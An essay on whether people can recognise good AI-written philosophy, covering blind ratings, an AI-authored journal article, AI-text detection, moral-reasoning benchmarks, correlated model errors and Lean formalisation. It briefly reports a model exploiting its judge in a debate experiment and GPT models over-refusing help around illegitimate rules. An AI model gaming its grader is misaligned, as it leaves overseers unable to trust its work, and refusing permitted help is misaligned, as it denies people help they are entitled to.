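Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic because readers can see how good Parfit is without being able to write like him. This is plausible partly because the hardest part of philosophy is often finding the right example or distinction, which the reader doesn't have to do. Devising the three populations in the mere addition paradox was difficult, but a student who sees them side by side can understand the problem within minutes.

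Parfit's readers have a lot of help, though. His best-known book, *Reasons and Persons*, came out in 1984, and other philosophers have been attacking and extending its arguments ever since. Someone who opens it today probably knows its reputation and can look up the strongest objections. The first person to read a new argument by an AI system would have neither advantage.

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked what people should do if an AI system reached a philosophical conclusion by arguments that even the smartest person could not follow. Another expected that in any field, checking an answer would be far easier than finding it, so people could still follow much of what AI discovered. A third gave chess as a counterexample, because checking whether a move is the best is no easier than finding the best move.

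You can check a finished Sudoku grid by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes. It is harder to check a friend's claim that White's best move in some chess position is to advance the queen. That move is good only if White has a good answer to every reply Black could make. Each of those answers is good only if White can also deal with whatever Black does next, and so on until the game ends.

Suppose also that every position allows about 30 moves, and that the friends look six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Finding White's best move by brute force means checking 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. Working out where the queen move leads means checking 30⁵, or about 24 million. Unless the queen move forces a win, they also have to check the rest to confirm that no other move is better. However far ahead they look, the second job is only 30 times smaller than the first, and each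 extra move makes both jobs 30 times larger. Computer scientists have proved that, as the board grows, no method can avoid this kind of explosive growth for either job.

Moral arguments may have the same structure. An argument succeeds only if every objection to it has an answer that holds up against further objections. In the dispute over the nine-step proof, Thornley's argument about tiny risks answered the objection that welfare has a gap in it. A defender of the gap could deny that people should rank prospects by expected value when the probabilities are so small, and someone else may have an answer to that. A reader's verdict could change at each stage, so a reader who stops too early may accept the wrong conclusion.

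A reply in the same discussion questioned whether this matters. It argued that if the only evidence that a move is best is that someone has tried all the others, nobody can learn anything general from it. Similarly, if philosophers have only endless arguments and counterarguments about a question, they haven't made much progress on it, and neither people nor AI systems should build on the result. The reply also asked for an example of useful knowledge that isn't much easier to check than to acquire.

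Chess may supply an example of good machine work that people struggle to recognise. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take hundreds of moves that look aimless even to grandmasters. Players use these results, but checking them independently means redoing much of the computation.

The reply is still right about most knowledge, because answers usually come with explanations. A newspaper's chess problem might ask for a move that forces checkmate on White's next turn. If each player has 30 possible moves each turn, a reader trying everything would face 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, lines of play. Once the newspaper prints the solution, with White's answer to each of Black's replies, only 30 lines are left to check. Good philosophy papers also leave the reader less to check, by setting out the main objections and answering them.

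The rules of chess determine every reply Black could make, so a reader can tell if the printed solution to a chess problem has left one out. But nobody has a complete list of objections to a moral argument. Moral arguments are therefore likely to be easiest to judge on well-explored questions, where critics have had years to find the objections that matter, and hardest on new questions, where people would most want help from AI.

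### Blind ratings

For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test every year from 2023 to 2025. They recruited 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students, a few of whom later dropped out. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, and a language model answered all of them. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5, using criteria they had designed together. The answers were anonymised, so a writer's reputation couldn't influence the ratings.

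| Year | Model | Average score, AI | Average score, professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher than the professors on all six criteria, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7). Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). All three models were much weaker than the best ones available by late 2026.

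Eleven human answers a year is a small sample of what professors can do, and the professors may not have tried very hard, since Meng and colleagues paid each participant 40 yuan (about $6) a year. The questions covered philosophy in general, including definitions and the interpretation of texts, so the scores are only indirect evidence about moral arguments.

Most of the raters were less qualified than the professors they were rating. When the study began, three of the 16 raters were undergraduates and only four had doctorates. The study is therefore a rough trial of the ladder, which also needs people to grade work above their own level. The 2023 scores are encouraging, because the raters could tell that GPT-3.5 was worse than a professor. The 2025 scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4.5 may have written better short answers, or the raters may have been unable to judge the answers well and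 rewarded fluent prose instead. A fluent answer can seem more rigorous and original than it is, which would raise its scores on every criterion.

Leading specialists could test this by rating the same answers after studying them for a week. If they agreed with the students, that would be good evidence that people can recognise philosophy above their own level. If they found serious mistakes in the answers the students liked best, developers would have a reason not to rely on student grades to improve models step by step.

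In yearly interviews, the same participants became more doubtful that AI could do real philosophy, even as they gave its answers higher marks. One complained that AI always works within a given framework and never questions it. Another thought philosophy had to come from lived experience. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) discusses a later version of the study, in which the researchers concluded that participants had failed to update their beliefs as the models improved. A less flattering interpretation is that participants kept changing their standard for real philosophy whenever AI met it. The researchers also suggest that the experience made participants think harder about what they value in philosophy, and Weinberg suspects there is some truth in both explanations.

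Meng and colleagues also raise the possibility that the scoring criteria missed some of what the participants cared about. If so, better criteria could reward an answer for questioning the premise of the question, which a grader can see, but not for its author having suffered, which no grader can see from the text alone. A ladder could not select for a quality that makes no difference to the text, but lacking that quality would not make the argument any worse.

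Blind ratings have favoured AI in law too. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which 16 American law professors wrote 40 typical questions about contracts and rated anonymous answers. They preferred the AI answers to their colleagues'. Law, like ethics, often requires judgement where there is no single right answer, but contract lawyers can compare an answer with statutes and past cases.

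In ethics, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models identify morally relevant facts and weigh them against each other at least as well as human experts. Models had shown limited moral reasoning on an earlier benchmark, MoReBench, which scored them against criteria written by people. The 2026 paper finds that results depend heavily on how researchers elicit the reasoning, and that even some smaller models do well under better conditions. Noticing everything relevant to a case is a large part of good moral advice, and people can recognise it fairly easily, because an overlooked consideration is usually obvious once someone mentions it. Noticing more helps less with a question like Quantity, where both sides already know the considerations but weigh them differently.

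AI systems are also getting better at judging philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested various models and found that newer ones generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger ones better than smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, did better than GPT-4.1. This was not obvious beforehand, since safety training could have made stronger models less likely to question widely accepted ideas. The result is encouraging for the later steps of the ladder, where AI systems do the grading, but it does not show that they can judge arguments better than the people whose ratings they would learn from.

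### The article that Claude mostly wrote

In August 2026 the peer-reviewed journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published an article that its editors knew Claude had mostly written. The thesis came from Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected errors and approved each draft, and Claude did the rest. The journal named Goldstein as the author and mentioned Claude only in the acknowledgments at the end.

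Goldstein clearly went beyond the passive approval that Schwitzgebel had warned about in Daily Nous. Goldstein's corrections are evidence that an expert can recognise at least some of a model's philosophical mistakes. But Goldstein was supervising a model that worked at roughly a student's level, and the ladder would require people to judge work closer to Parfit's.

Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, describes the reaction as a "minor furor". One complaint was that a reader could read the whole article before learning of Claude's part in it. The editor accepted that journals might need to require more prominent disclosure notices, and said readers' comments could influence the journal's eventual policy.

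Within two weeks, associate editor Seth Lazar announced the journal's policy, which prohibited all AI-authored content. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the reasoning was that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. The journal gave priority to identifying talent because people have many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to show that they can produce it.

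This reason would apply equally to a brilliant article, so the ban is not evidence that philosophers cannot recognise good work by AI. The decision to publish is not strong evidence that they can, because the editors knew how Goldstein had produced the article and, in Linacre's account, published it partly to start a debate. An editor who wants a debate may accept a paper that would otherwise have been borderline.

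Referees' attitudes to AI can also distort their verdicts in the other direction. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one contributor describes recommending rejection and giving reasons that don't mention AI. Another is uncomfortable with rejecting an otherwise publishable paper because AI wrote it. If many referees look for other reasons to reject papers they suspect AI wrote, a high rejection rate would show little about the quality of those papers.

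Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that some referees use AI to write their reports and that journals are flooded with AI-generated submissions. If an AI-written paper passed review because a model recommended it, its acceptance would provide no evidence about human judgement. Editors from many leading philosophy journals plan to meet at New York University in April 2027 to discuss a common response. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that one response would suit the whole profession and would prefer different groups to try different policies.

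### How much AI text is already in the journals

Goldstein disclosed Claude's role, but many authors probably don't disclose their use of AI. Max Noichl, a philosopher at Utrecht University, estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance (Daily Nous, *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?*, 2026). To get this figure, he ran 11,957 published papers through MELD, a program trained to distinguish AI-written text from human writing.

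MELD gives each text a score, and the user chooses the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Noichl set this threshold using papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which appeared before ChatGPT, so that MELD would wrongly flag 1% of them. MELD's developers report that at that level it catches 99.7% of the AI texts in their own test set. If that 1% rate has stayed the same, false alarms explain at most one of the twelve percentage points.

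The error rate may have changed, however. People who read a lot of AI prose may start to write like it, which would make the estimate too high. MELD may also miss text from the newest models, which would make the estimate too low. Noichl suspects that a commercial detector, Pangram, is somewhat more accurate, and Pangram's developers report one false alarm in 10,000. But using it on the whole sample would have cost nearly $60,000, at about $5 a paper.

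MELD flags any text that seems to have passed through a language model. It could flag a paper whose author worked out the argument alone and then had a model translate it from Portuguese, as well as one written entirely by a model. Noichl's figure therefore shows that AI wording often gets through review at decent journals, but not that reviewers accepted arguments that AI had come up with. Referees who judge a paper by whether it sounds as if a person wrote it are relying on a poor test.

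### The AI Philosophy Competition

A more direct test is under way. Thornley, whose theorems address the gap in welfare, has organised an AI Philosophy Competition with Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore. Its stated purpose is to measure AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community" (Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. Entrants could give the AI some guidance, but it had to do most of the writing, and they had to explain in a report how they produced each essay.

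The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Cian Dorr. They will award $6,000 for the three best essays and up to $5,000 more for creative methods. The organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Forethought is paying for the competition.

AI agents can enter on their own initiative if a person supplies a real name and email address and acts as custodian. Weinberg received a message from an agent called Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words and was having trouble with this rule.

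The results should be much better evidence of how good AI philosophy can be than Goldstein's article is. The judges are experts with no journal's reputation to protect, and they can read the essays knowing that AI wrote them without having to decide whether to disqualify them for it. The reports on method may be just as informative. One observer predicted that the winning methods would mostly fix weaknesses that AI companies are likely to remove anyway, rather than make lasting improvements to AI philosophy.

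The reports should also show how selective the entrants were. An entrant could have a model write a hundred essays and then submit the best three. If a careful entrant's selections won while unselected essays from the same model did badly, the result would reflect the entrant's judgement as much as the model's ability. It would also be encouraging for human oversight, because it would mean at least some people can pick out a model's best work.

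The competition does not include essays written by people, so it won't show whether the winning AI essay is better than a typical journal article. The organisers could learn more by secretly giving the judges a few unpublished human essays to score alongside the finalists. They could also publish each judge's scores separately. If judges who reject an essay's conclusion rate it as highly as judges who accept it, that would support Bentham's Bulldog's idea that graders can reward good reasoning regardless of the conclusion.

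### Persuasive mistakes

Even if the judges all agree on the winner, they will have recognised skill, which does not guarantee truth. Totalists can admire Parfit even though he looked for a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. One proposal for letting journals publish AI-written papers defines an excellent paper as original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful, but a paper could be all of these and still reach a false conclusion.

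Goldstein told Daily Nous that the aim of using AI was to discover "new, important truths". Publication in a good journal is some evidence that an argument is new and important, but much weaker evidence that its conclusion is true, because good journals regularly publish papers that contradict each other.

Skill and truth are still connected, because skilled philosophers avoid some mistakes. How easy it is to catch the error in a persuasive argument depends on the kind of error. A false factual claim is the easiest to catch, because a specialist can look it up. Careful readers can miss an invalid step for years, as they did with the one in Arrhenius's sixth theorem, but a proof assistant could catch it.

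An argument can also be valid and factually accurate but fail because of an objection its author never mentions. A reader who doesn't think of the objection will find the argument convincing, unless a critic in a debate raises it. The most dangerous argument is one that rests on a false moral premise nearly everyone finds attractive, because a critic could expose it only with an example that makes people doubt the premise.

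These problems get worse when AI writes many arguments. Suppose a system writes a thousand, and a judge picks the one that seems best. Part of its apparent lead over a typical argument will come from the judge's mistakes. If the arguments' quality and the judge's errors follow independent bell curves of equal width, error accounts for half of that lead on average. If the error curve is twice as wide, error accounts for four-fifths. It is still sensible to choose the winner, which is probably better than average, but people should trust it less than the judge's rating suggests. This hardly matters in mathematics, because the kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof.

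The calculation also assumes that the system hasn't learned to exploit the judge the way the model in Google DeepMind's debate experiment did. If it has, even more of the winner's lead could come from error.

Researchers can test whether a system's moral arguments persuade people of something false, even without knowing the right answer. They could ask the same system to write its best case for Quantity and its best case against it, then give each to a separate group of careful readers. If most people in both groups end up agreeing with the case they read, at least one group has been persuaded of something false, assuming there is a fact about Quantity. Researchers could then measure whether adding a critic, giving readers more time to reflect or letting them read both sides makes the two groups' verdicts more similar.

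## Does skill learned on checkable problems carry over to ethics?

AI systems might become good at ethics by training on mathematics and programming problems, which developers have in huge supply, without anyone having to grade their moral arguments. A student who learns to spot gaps in proofs may also get better at spotting gaps in moral arguments. If the skill doesn't carry over in AI, it will become much better at helping people do things than at helping them decide what to do.

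### Rewards with and without an answer key

To train a model with automatic rewards, developers start with questions whose answers they already know, such as 17 × 6. The model writes out its working and an answer, and a short program compares the answer with 102. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a version in which the reward is 1 for a match and −1 for anything else. The training software then makes rewarded attempts more likely and penalised ones less likely. Over thousands of problems, habits that lead to right answers, such as double-checking a calculation, should become more common even though nobody rewards them directly. AlphaProof learned in much the same way, with Lean checking its proofs in place of an answer key.

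No program can check advice about Ann's lunch by comparing it with a stored answer. Developers can instead use a reward model, which learns from many pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. They can also write a list of criteria, each worth some points, for an AI grader to check one at a time. The list for Ann's case might give 3 points for noticing that the child could die, 2 for suggesting that she message her friend, and 3 for not advising her to walk past the pond. An answer that leaves out only the message gets 6 points out of 8, and the developer can use that score as a reward.

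AI graders make this affordable. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning that uses such lists, compared several graders with human experts. The most accurate cost $156 to run on the trial, and one that was nearly as accurate cost $1.91. For creative writing, *Writing-Zero* instead trains an AI critic to compare two pieces, then uses the critic's verdicts to train the model that does the writing.

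Criteria are easier to apply than a general instruction to reward good advice, but whoever writes them can pass on their own moral views, as the graders in the ladder proposal can.

### From mathematics to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how far skills carry over in each direction between checkable and open-ended tasks. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training method but varying the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. Some copies were trained on competition mathematics. Another was trained on open-ended requests from a chat dataset, and a reward model scored its responses without a correct answer to compare them with. The researchers tested every copy on mathematics, programming and conversation. In the conversation test, a larger AI model judged whether each copy's answer was better than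 a reference model's.

| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Programming tasks solved | Conversation comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with an answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics clearly improved conversation, by about half as much as training on conversation did, though some of the gain may only reflect a raw model learning to give complete answers. Training on more checkable questions might not close the gap. Other researchers had trained a model of the same size on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, and it won only 30.3% of its comparisons. When Yin and colleagues used a second AI judge, all the conversation scores fell, but the chat-trained copy still scored much higher.

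The chat-trained copy also did almost as well at mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about what correct reasoning looks like. They could confirm the improvement in mathematics with an answer key. Moral advice has no answer key, so it would be hard to tell whether a reward model had learned what is right or what people like to hear.

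The experiment is good evidence that some skill carries over to open-ended tasks. It is weaker evidence about how much would carry over to moral philosophy in the largest models, because it used small models that gave short answers without extended reasoning, and none of the tests was about ethics.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between frontier models' performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Part of the evidence is a trial in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. But the agents may have failed because research projects are long and messy, rather than because such projects lack an answer key. A moral argument can be a few pages long, and philosophers rated GPT-4.5's short answers above those of professors. The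 gap could also widen while AI improves at both kinds of task. AI's skill at ethics will probably lag behind its skill at mathematics, but these results don't suggest that it will stop improving.

### What tests of moral reasoning count as a good answer

*MoReBench* has the most direct comparison between moral reasoning and checkable skills. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each list. An AI grader then checked models' reasoning against the criteria for half the dilemmas. The models' scores had almost no relationship with their results in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, or with their popularity among users. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

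That is weak evidence against skill carrying over. The comparison covers at most 14 models, so the true correlation could easily be 0.6 even if the measured one is 0.2. The grader mostly read the models' visible reasoning, which favours models that write everything down. In several model families a smaller model beat the largest one, possibly because the largest one worked out more without writing it down. Models from different companies also differ in many ways besides how much mathematics they practised. A better test would copy Yin's design but replace the conversation test with moral dilemmas.

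The models, the best available in 2025, satisfied on average 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other logically. Gemini 2.5 Pro was very strong at competition mathematics but satisfied 27% of the logical weighing criteria. In one case it failed to identify that relying on an AI chess tutor could make students play worse in their next tournament.

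The philosopher Seth Lazar is far more optimistic. His *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) reviews several tests, most from his own lab, and concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable" for AI. His main evidence is *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, which he wrote with Menghang Zhu. They asked models to write the criteria, as the experts had. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of what the experts had included, weighted by importance, whereas its ordinary answers had scored 71%. They also judged that 44% of the experts' lists broke *MoReBench*'s rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by about 18 points.

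This is a convincing reply to the claim that models don't know which considerations matter, but it shows less about how well they weigh those considerations. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model by 2026 standards, wrote lists that covered 81% of the experts' considerations, though its ordinary answers scored only 54%. Either noticing the relevant considerations is easy, or the test can't distinguish good moral reasoners from mediocre ones. It would help to know how much of one expert's list a second expert, working alone, would cover.

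Lazar's lab also found that models still notice the morally relevant facts of a case when irrelevant text surrounds them, although the added text completely confused a very small model. In another study, researchers asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed. Grok, made by xAI, helped with nearly everything, including some clearly harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better.

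Lazar thinks the refusals are a side effect of training models to obey their own rules, which also makes them enforce other people's rules. If so, what a model learns in one area can carry over to another and do harm there. The refusals also illustrate his distinction between recognising moral reasons and acting on them, though most of his evidence is about recognising them.

| Test | What counts as a good answer | Who decided |
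|---|---|---|
| *MoReBench* | Reasoning that satisfies the criteria | 53 experts, with an AI grader applying their criteria |
| *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* | A list that includes the experts' considerations | The same experts and the same AI grader |
| Lazar's test with irrelevant text | Picking out the same facts as without the irrelevant text | The model itself, through its earlier answer |
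| Lazar's test of bad rules | Helping when a rule lacks authority and refusing when refusal is justified | The researchers, who designed and reviewed the cases |

None of these tests depends on a dilemma having one right answer. Lazar asks only whether a response is reasonable, meaning well argued and within the range of views a society can accept. He takes this standard from Rawls, who thought people in a liberal democracy will always disagree about deep moral questions. A strict libertarian who thinks people owe each other only non-interference would meet the standard. Lazar finds that acceptable in a person but is less sure about a superintelligent AI.

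*MoReBench* checked that its criteria don't favour particular conclusions. Two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite answers to 30 dilemmas, and their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, too close to count as a real difference. This makes the test fair to both sides, but it also means that a developer who trained a model on those scores could improve its arguments without bringing its conclusions any closer to the truth.

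### When models agree

Even if no test can show that a conclusion is right, agreement between models might be evidence that it is. Bentham's Bulldog suggested looking for such agreement, and the arithmetic of voting shows why this could work. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

```
all three right:    0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7      = 0.343
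exactly two right:  3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3  = 0.441
majority right:     0.343 + 0.441        = 0.784
```

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 78% of the time. With fifteen such judges, the majority is right about 95% of the time. Three copies of one judge always vote the same way, so their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. Voting makes results worse when each judge is usually wrong. If a common prejudice leaves each judge only 30% likely to be right, a majority of three is right about 22% of the time, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent.

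Language models are somewhere between independent judges and copies of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models may therefore be worse at catching each other's errors.

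More recent results are no more encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Rates like 60% and 87% can make agreement seem more misleading than it is, because they leave out every question that at least one model got right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure that counts every question where at least one of two models is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 10 questions. Both miss five of the same questions and give the same wrong answer to four of them. They share 80% of their errors by Kim's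 measure (four out of five), but 27% by the broader measure (four out of fifteen).

These two models agree on 89 questions and are right on 85 of them, or 96%, compared with 90% for either model alone. With four possible answers and independent mistakes, the figure would be over 99%. So agreement can be useful evidence even when models share many mistakes. But the calculation requires knowing how often each model is right, and nobody knows that for questions like whether Quantity is true. Also, on a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

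In a task closer to moral judgement, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and people rated some of the same pairs. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a typical correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. This probably overstates the models' shared mistakes, because if a person gave one résumé an eccentric score, every model that scored it sensibly would seem to make the same error. Researchers would have the same problem in ethics if they treated a panel of philosophers as the answer key.

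In *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) gave ethical dilemmas to seven models from different companies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models generally reached the same decisions, but Neuman and colleagues assume that all seven learned from basically the same text, so the models could share its moral mistakes.

Models may share habits of moral reasoning too. *MoReBench* asked models to reason within five moral theories, and on average they did best with Kant's ethics and utilitarianism and worst with a theory that bases morality on mutually beneficial agreements. The researchers suggest this might be because of common training methods, or because academics have written more about the theories the models handled best. Either way, a group of models could agree on a utilitarian answer because they are good at making utilitarian arguments.

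So if ten leading models all accepted Quantity, that would be modest evidence for it at best, and much weaker than ten independent opinions.

### More consistent or more correct?

Extra reasoning seems to make models' values more consistent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders", each a series of seven outcomes ordered from least to most desirable. AI models and human reviewers checked the order beforehand. An invented example runs from a treatment that slightly eases a patient's pain to one that cures it. A model that prefers the weakest treatment to a new public library should also prefer every stronger treatment to the library. The researchers asked models to compare each outcome with 30 alternatives, 20 times per pair, and counted how often a model's preference rose or stayed level all the way up the ladder.

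| GPT-5.4 version | Consistent, reasoning off | Consistent, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every version, but larger models did not reliably do better, since Mini beat the larger standard version whether reasoning was on or off. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Even so, Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier research had overstated how coherent models' values are.

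Lazar cares about coherence because people can't predict what an incoherent system will do in a new situation. That is a good reason to want coherence, but a coherent system can still be wrong. A model that gave no weight to animals' pain could get a perfect score for coherence as long as it did so every time. Bentham's Bulldog likewise worries that careful reflection might remove the contradictions from a superintelligence's beliefs but leave its mistaken starting points in place.

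Researchers could test whether training on checkable problems improves moral judgement by deliberately giving models a moral mistake. They might train some copies of a model to believe, with supporting arguments, that left-handed people's pain matters less. They would then train all the copies further on mathematics and code alone. If this training only makes models more consistent, the altered copies will apply this view more uniformly. If it also improves moral judgement, they should start to reject the view.

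The experiment would need a control, because almost any further training might make a model forget something it had recently learned. Some of the altered copies could be trained to translate weather reports instead. If only the copies trained on mathematics dropped the mistake, that would be some evidence that mathematical training had improved their moral judgement. The researchers would still have to rule out that these copies dropped the mistake only because it clashed with everything else they believed about pain, which would be another gain in consistency. A model trained only on the writings of a society with that prejudice would be a harder and more informative test.

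Researchers could then use the same method to test Quantity. They would train one group of copies to defend total utilitarianism and another to defend critical-level theory, and give both groups the same mathematical training. If each group defended its original view more skilfully afterward, skill would have carried over without settling the dispute. If both groups came to accept Quantity, and the same training had also removed the deliberate mistakes, that would be evidence for Quantity.

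Practising mathematics might also just bias models towards simple rules, which would favour total utilitarianism whether or not it is true. So the deliberate mistakes should include simple ones. Average utilitarianism would be a good choice, because it is about as simple as total utilitarianism and most philosophers are confident that it is wrong. If the copies dropped the complicated mistakes but kept that one, their agreement on Quantity would probably be due to a bias towards simple rules.

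## What mathematicians had prepared and what moral philosophers could prepare

Before researchers could train some models to defend total utilitarianism and others to defend critical-level theory, someone would have to write down exactly what each theory claims. Mathematicians had done a lot of similar work before the AI results of 2026. For example, number theorists had vetted mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Levent Alpöge released the proof made with Claude.

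### A library that people review

Hales recounts that Mathlib began in 2017, when Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl took parts of Lean's core library and started a separate library for mathematics. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) describes a project with little central control, in which people with very different interests argued about design in public.

Anyone can propose an addition to Mathlib, but one of about 30 maintainers has to approve it. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) explains why people review proofs that Lean has already accepted. There are usually several ways to define a mathematical object, and a clumsy choice makes later work harder. Experienced contributors give many proposals a first review, and programs check for common mistakes. One prototype warns about subtracting natural numbers, because Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural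 numbers. Even with this help, about 1,500 proposals were open in mid-2025.

Mathlib saves a lot of work when it has the right definitions. In November 2023 Terence Tao and three colleagues proved a conjecture about sets of numbers whose sums often coincide, and Tao then led volunteers who formalised the proof in about three weeks. According to Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, mathlib already had most of the definitions they needed. It lacked Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the volunteers spent much of the first week adding that and other basic probability theory.

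Other gaps take much more work to fill. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean takes over 10,000 extra lines because, as Kevin Buzzard explains on Xena, mathlib lacks definitions such as the cycle class map, which connects the smaller shapes inside a geometric space to the algebra that describes the space. People would have to check those lines before they could rely on a proof.

### Lists of questions and exact statements

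In early 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a list of Erdős's problems because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. Erdős had scattered them across more than 1,000 papers, sometimes in ambiguous wording, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. He put the list on a website, thinking he might be the only person to use it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how AI companies later realised that the list could serve as a benchmark. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

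The list had mistakes, but its users could correct them. On Christmas Day 2025, a student announced that he and a friend had used AI to solve problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977.

Formal Conjectures, a public collection begun at Google DeepMind, puts such problems into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are unsolved research problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every addition. Contributors also prove easy facts about new definitions to check that they behave as expected. AI systems regularly try to prove or disprove the statements, and when one succeeds on an open problem, it is usually because the statement contains a mistake.

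The project has corrected 291 such mistakes. In about 87% of them, the original wording was clear and the translation into Lean was wrong. In others, the original was at fault. Attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978, for example, showed that the question needed several extra conditions, which Bloom's site now includes. The project still misses some mistakes. An audit of 100 statements in an early release found 14 that did not match their sources, though only three made the problem easier in a way that could produce a false success.

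This work was useful when OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's Lean proof used the statement from Formal Conjectures with only superficial changes, so the company had not written the test for its own proof.

### Splitting a proof into small pieces

Tao's volunteers could work quickly partly because he had divided the proof into steps of about five lines, where a research paper might use steps of 20. He posted a list of unproved steps, and people claimed the ones they wanted. Tao (2023) thought writing the readable plan for the project mattered as much as writing the Lean code. Someone can prove one step without understanding the whole proof, a benefit Tao called "decoupling" in another post. In an interview with the Simons Foundation, de Moura compared the mathematician's role to a program manager's.

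Tao's next project took this much further. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe how more than fifty people worked out which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. That is about 22 million questions, and many have short answers. For example, does every operation that gives the same result in either order also give the same result however you group it? Averaging shows that it does not:

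```
average of 0 and (average of 0 and 4) = average of 0 and 2 = 1
(average of 0 and 0) averaged with 4  = average of 0 and 4 = 2
```

Someone could contribute this counterexample without knowing anything about the other questions. Only about 600,000 of the 22 million questions needed a direct proof in Lean, because the answers to the rest followed from those.

Work that people have divided into tasks for strangers is also easy to give to AI. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao reported in June 2026 that AI was finishing tasks in one of his number theory projects within hours. Weeks earlier, skilled volunteers had needed weeks for the same kind of task.

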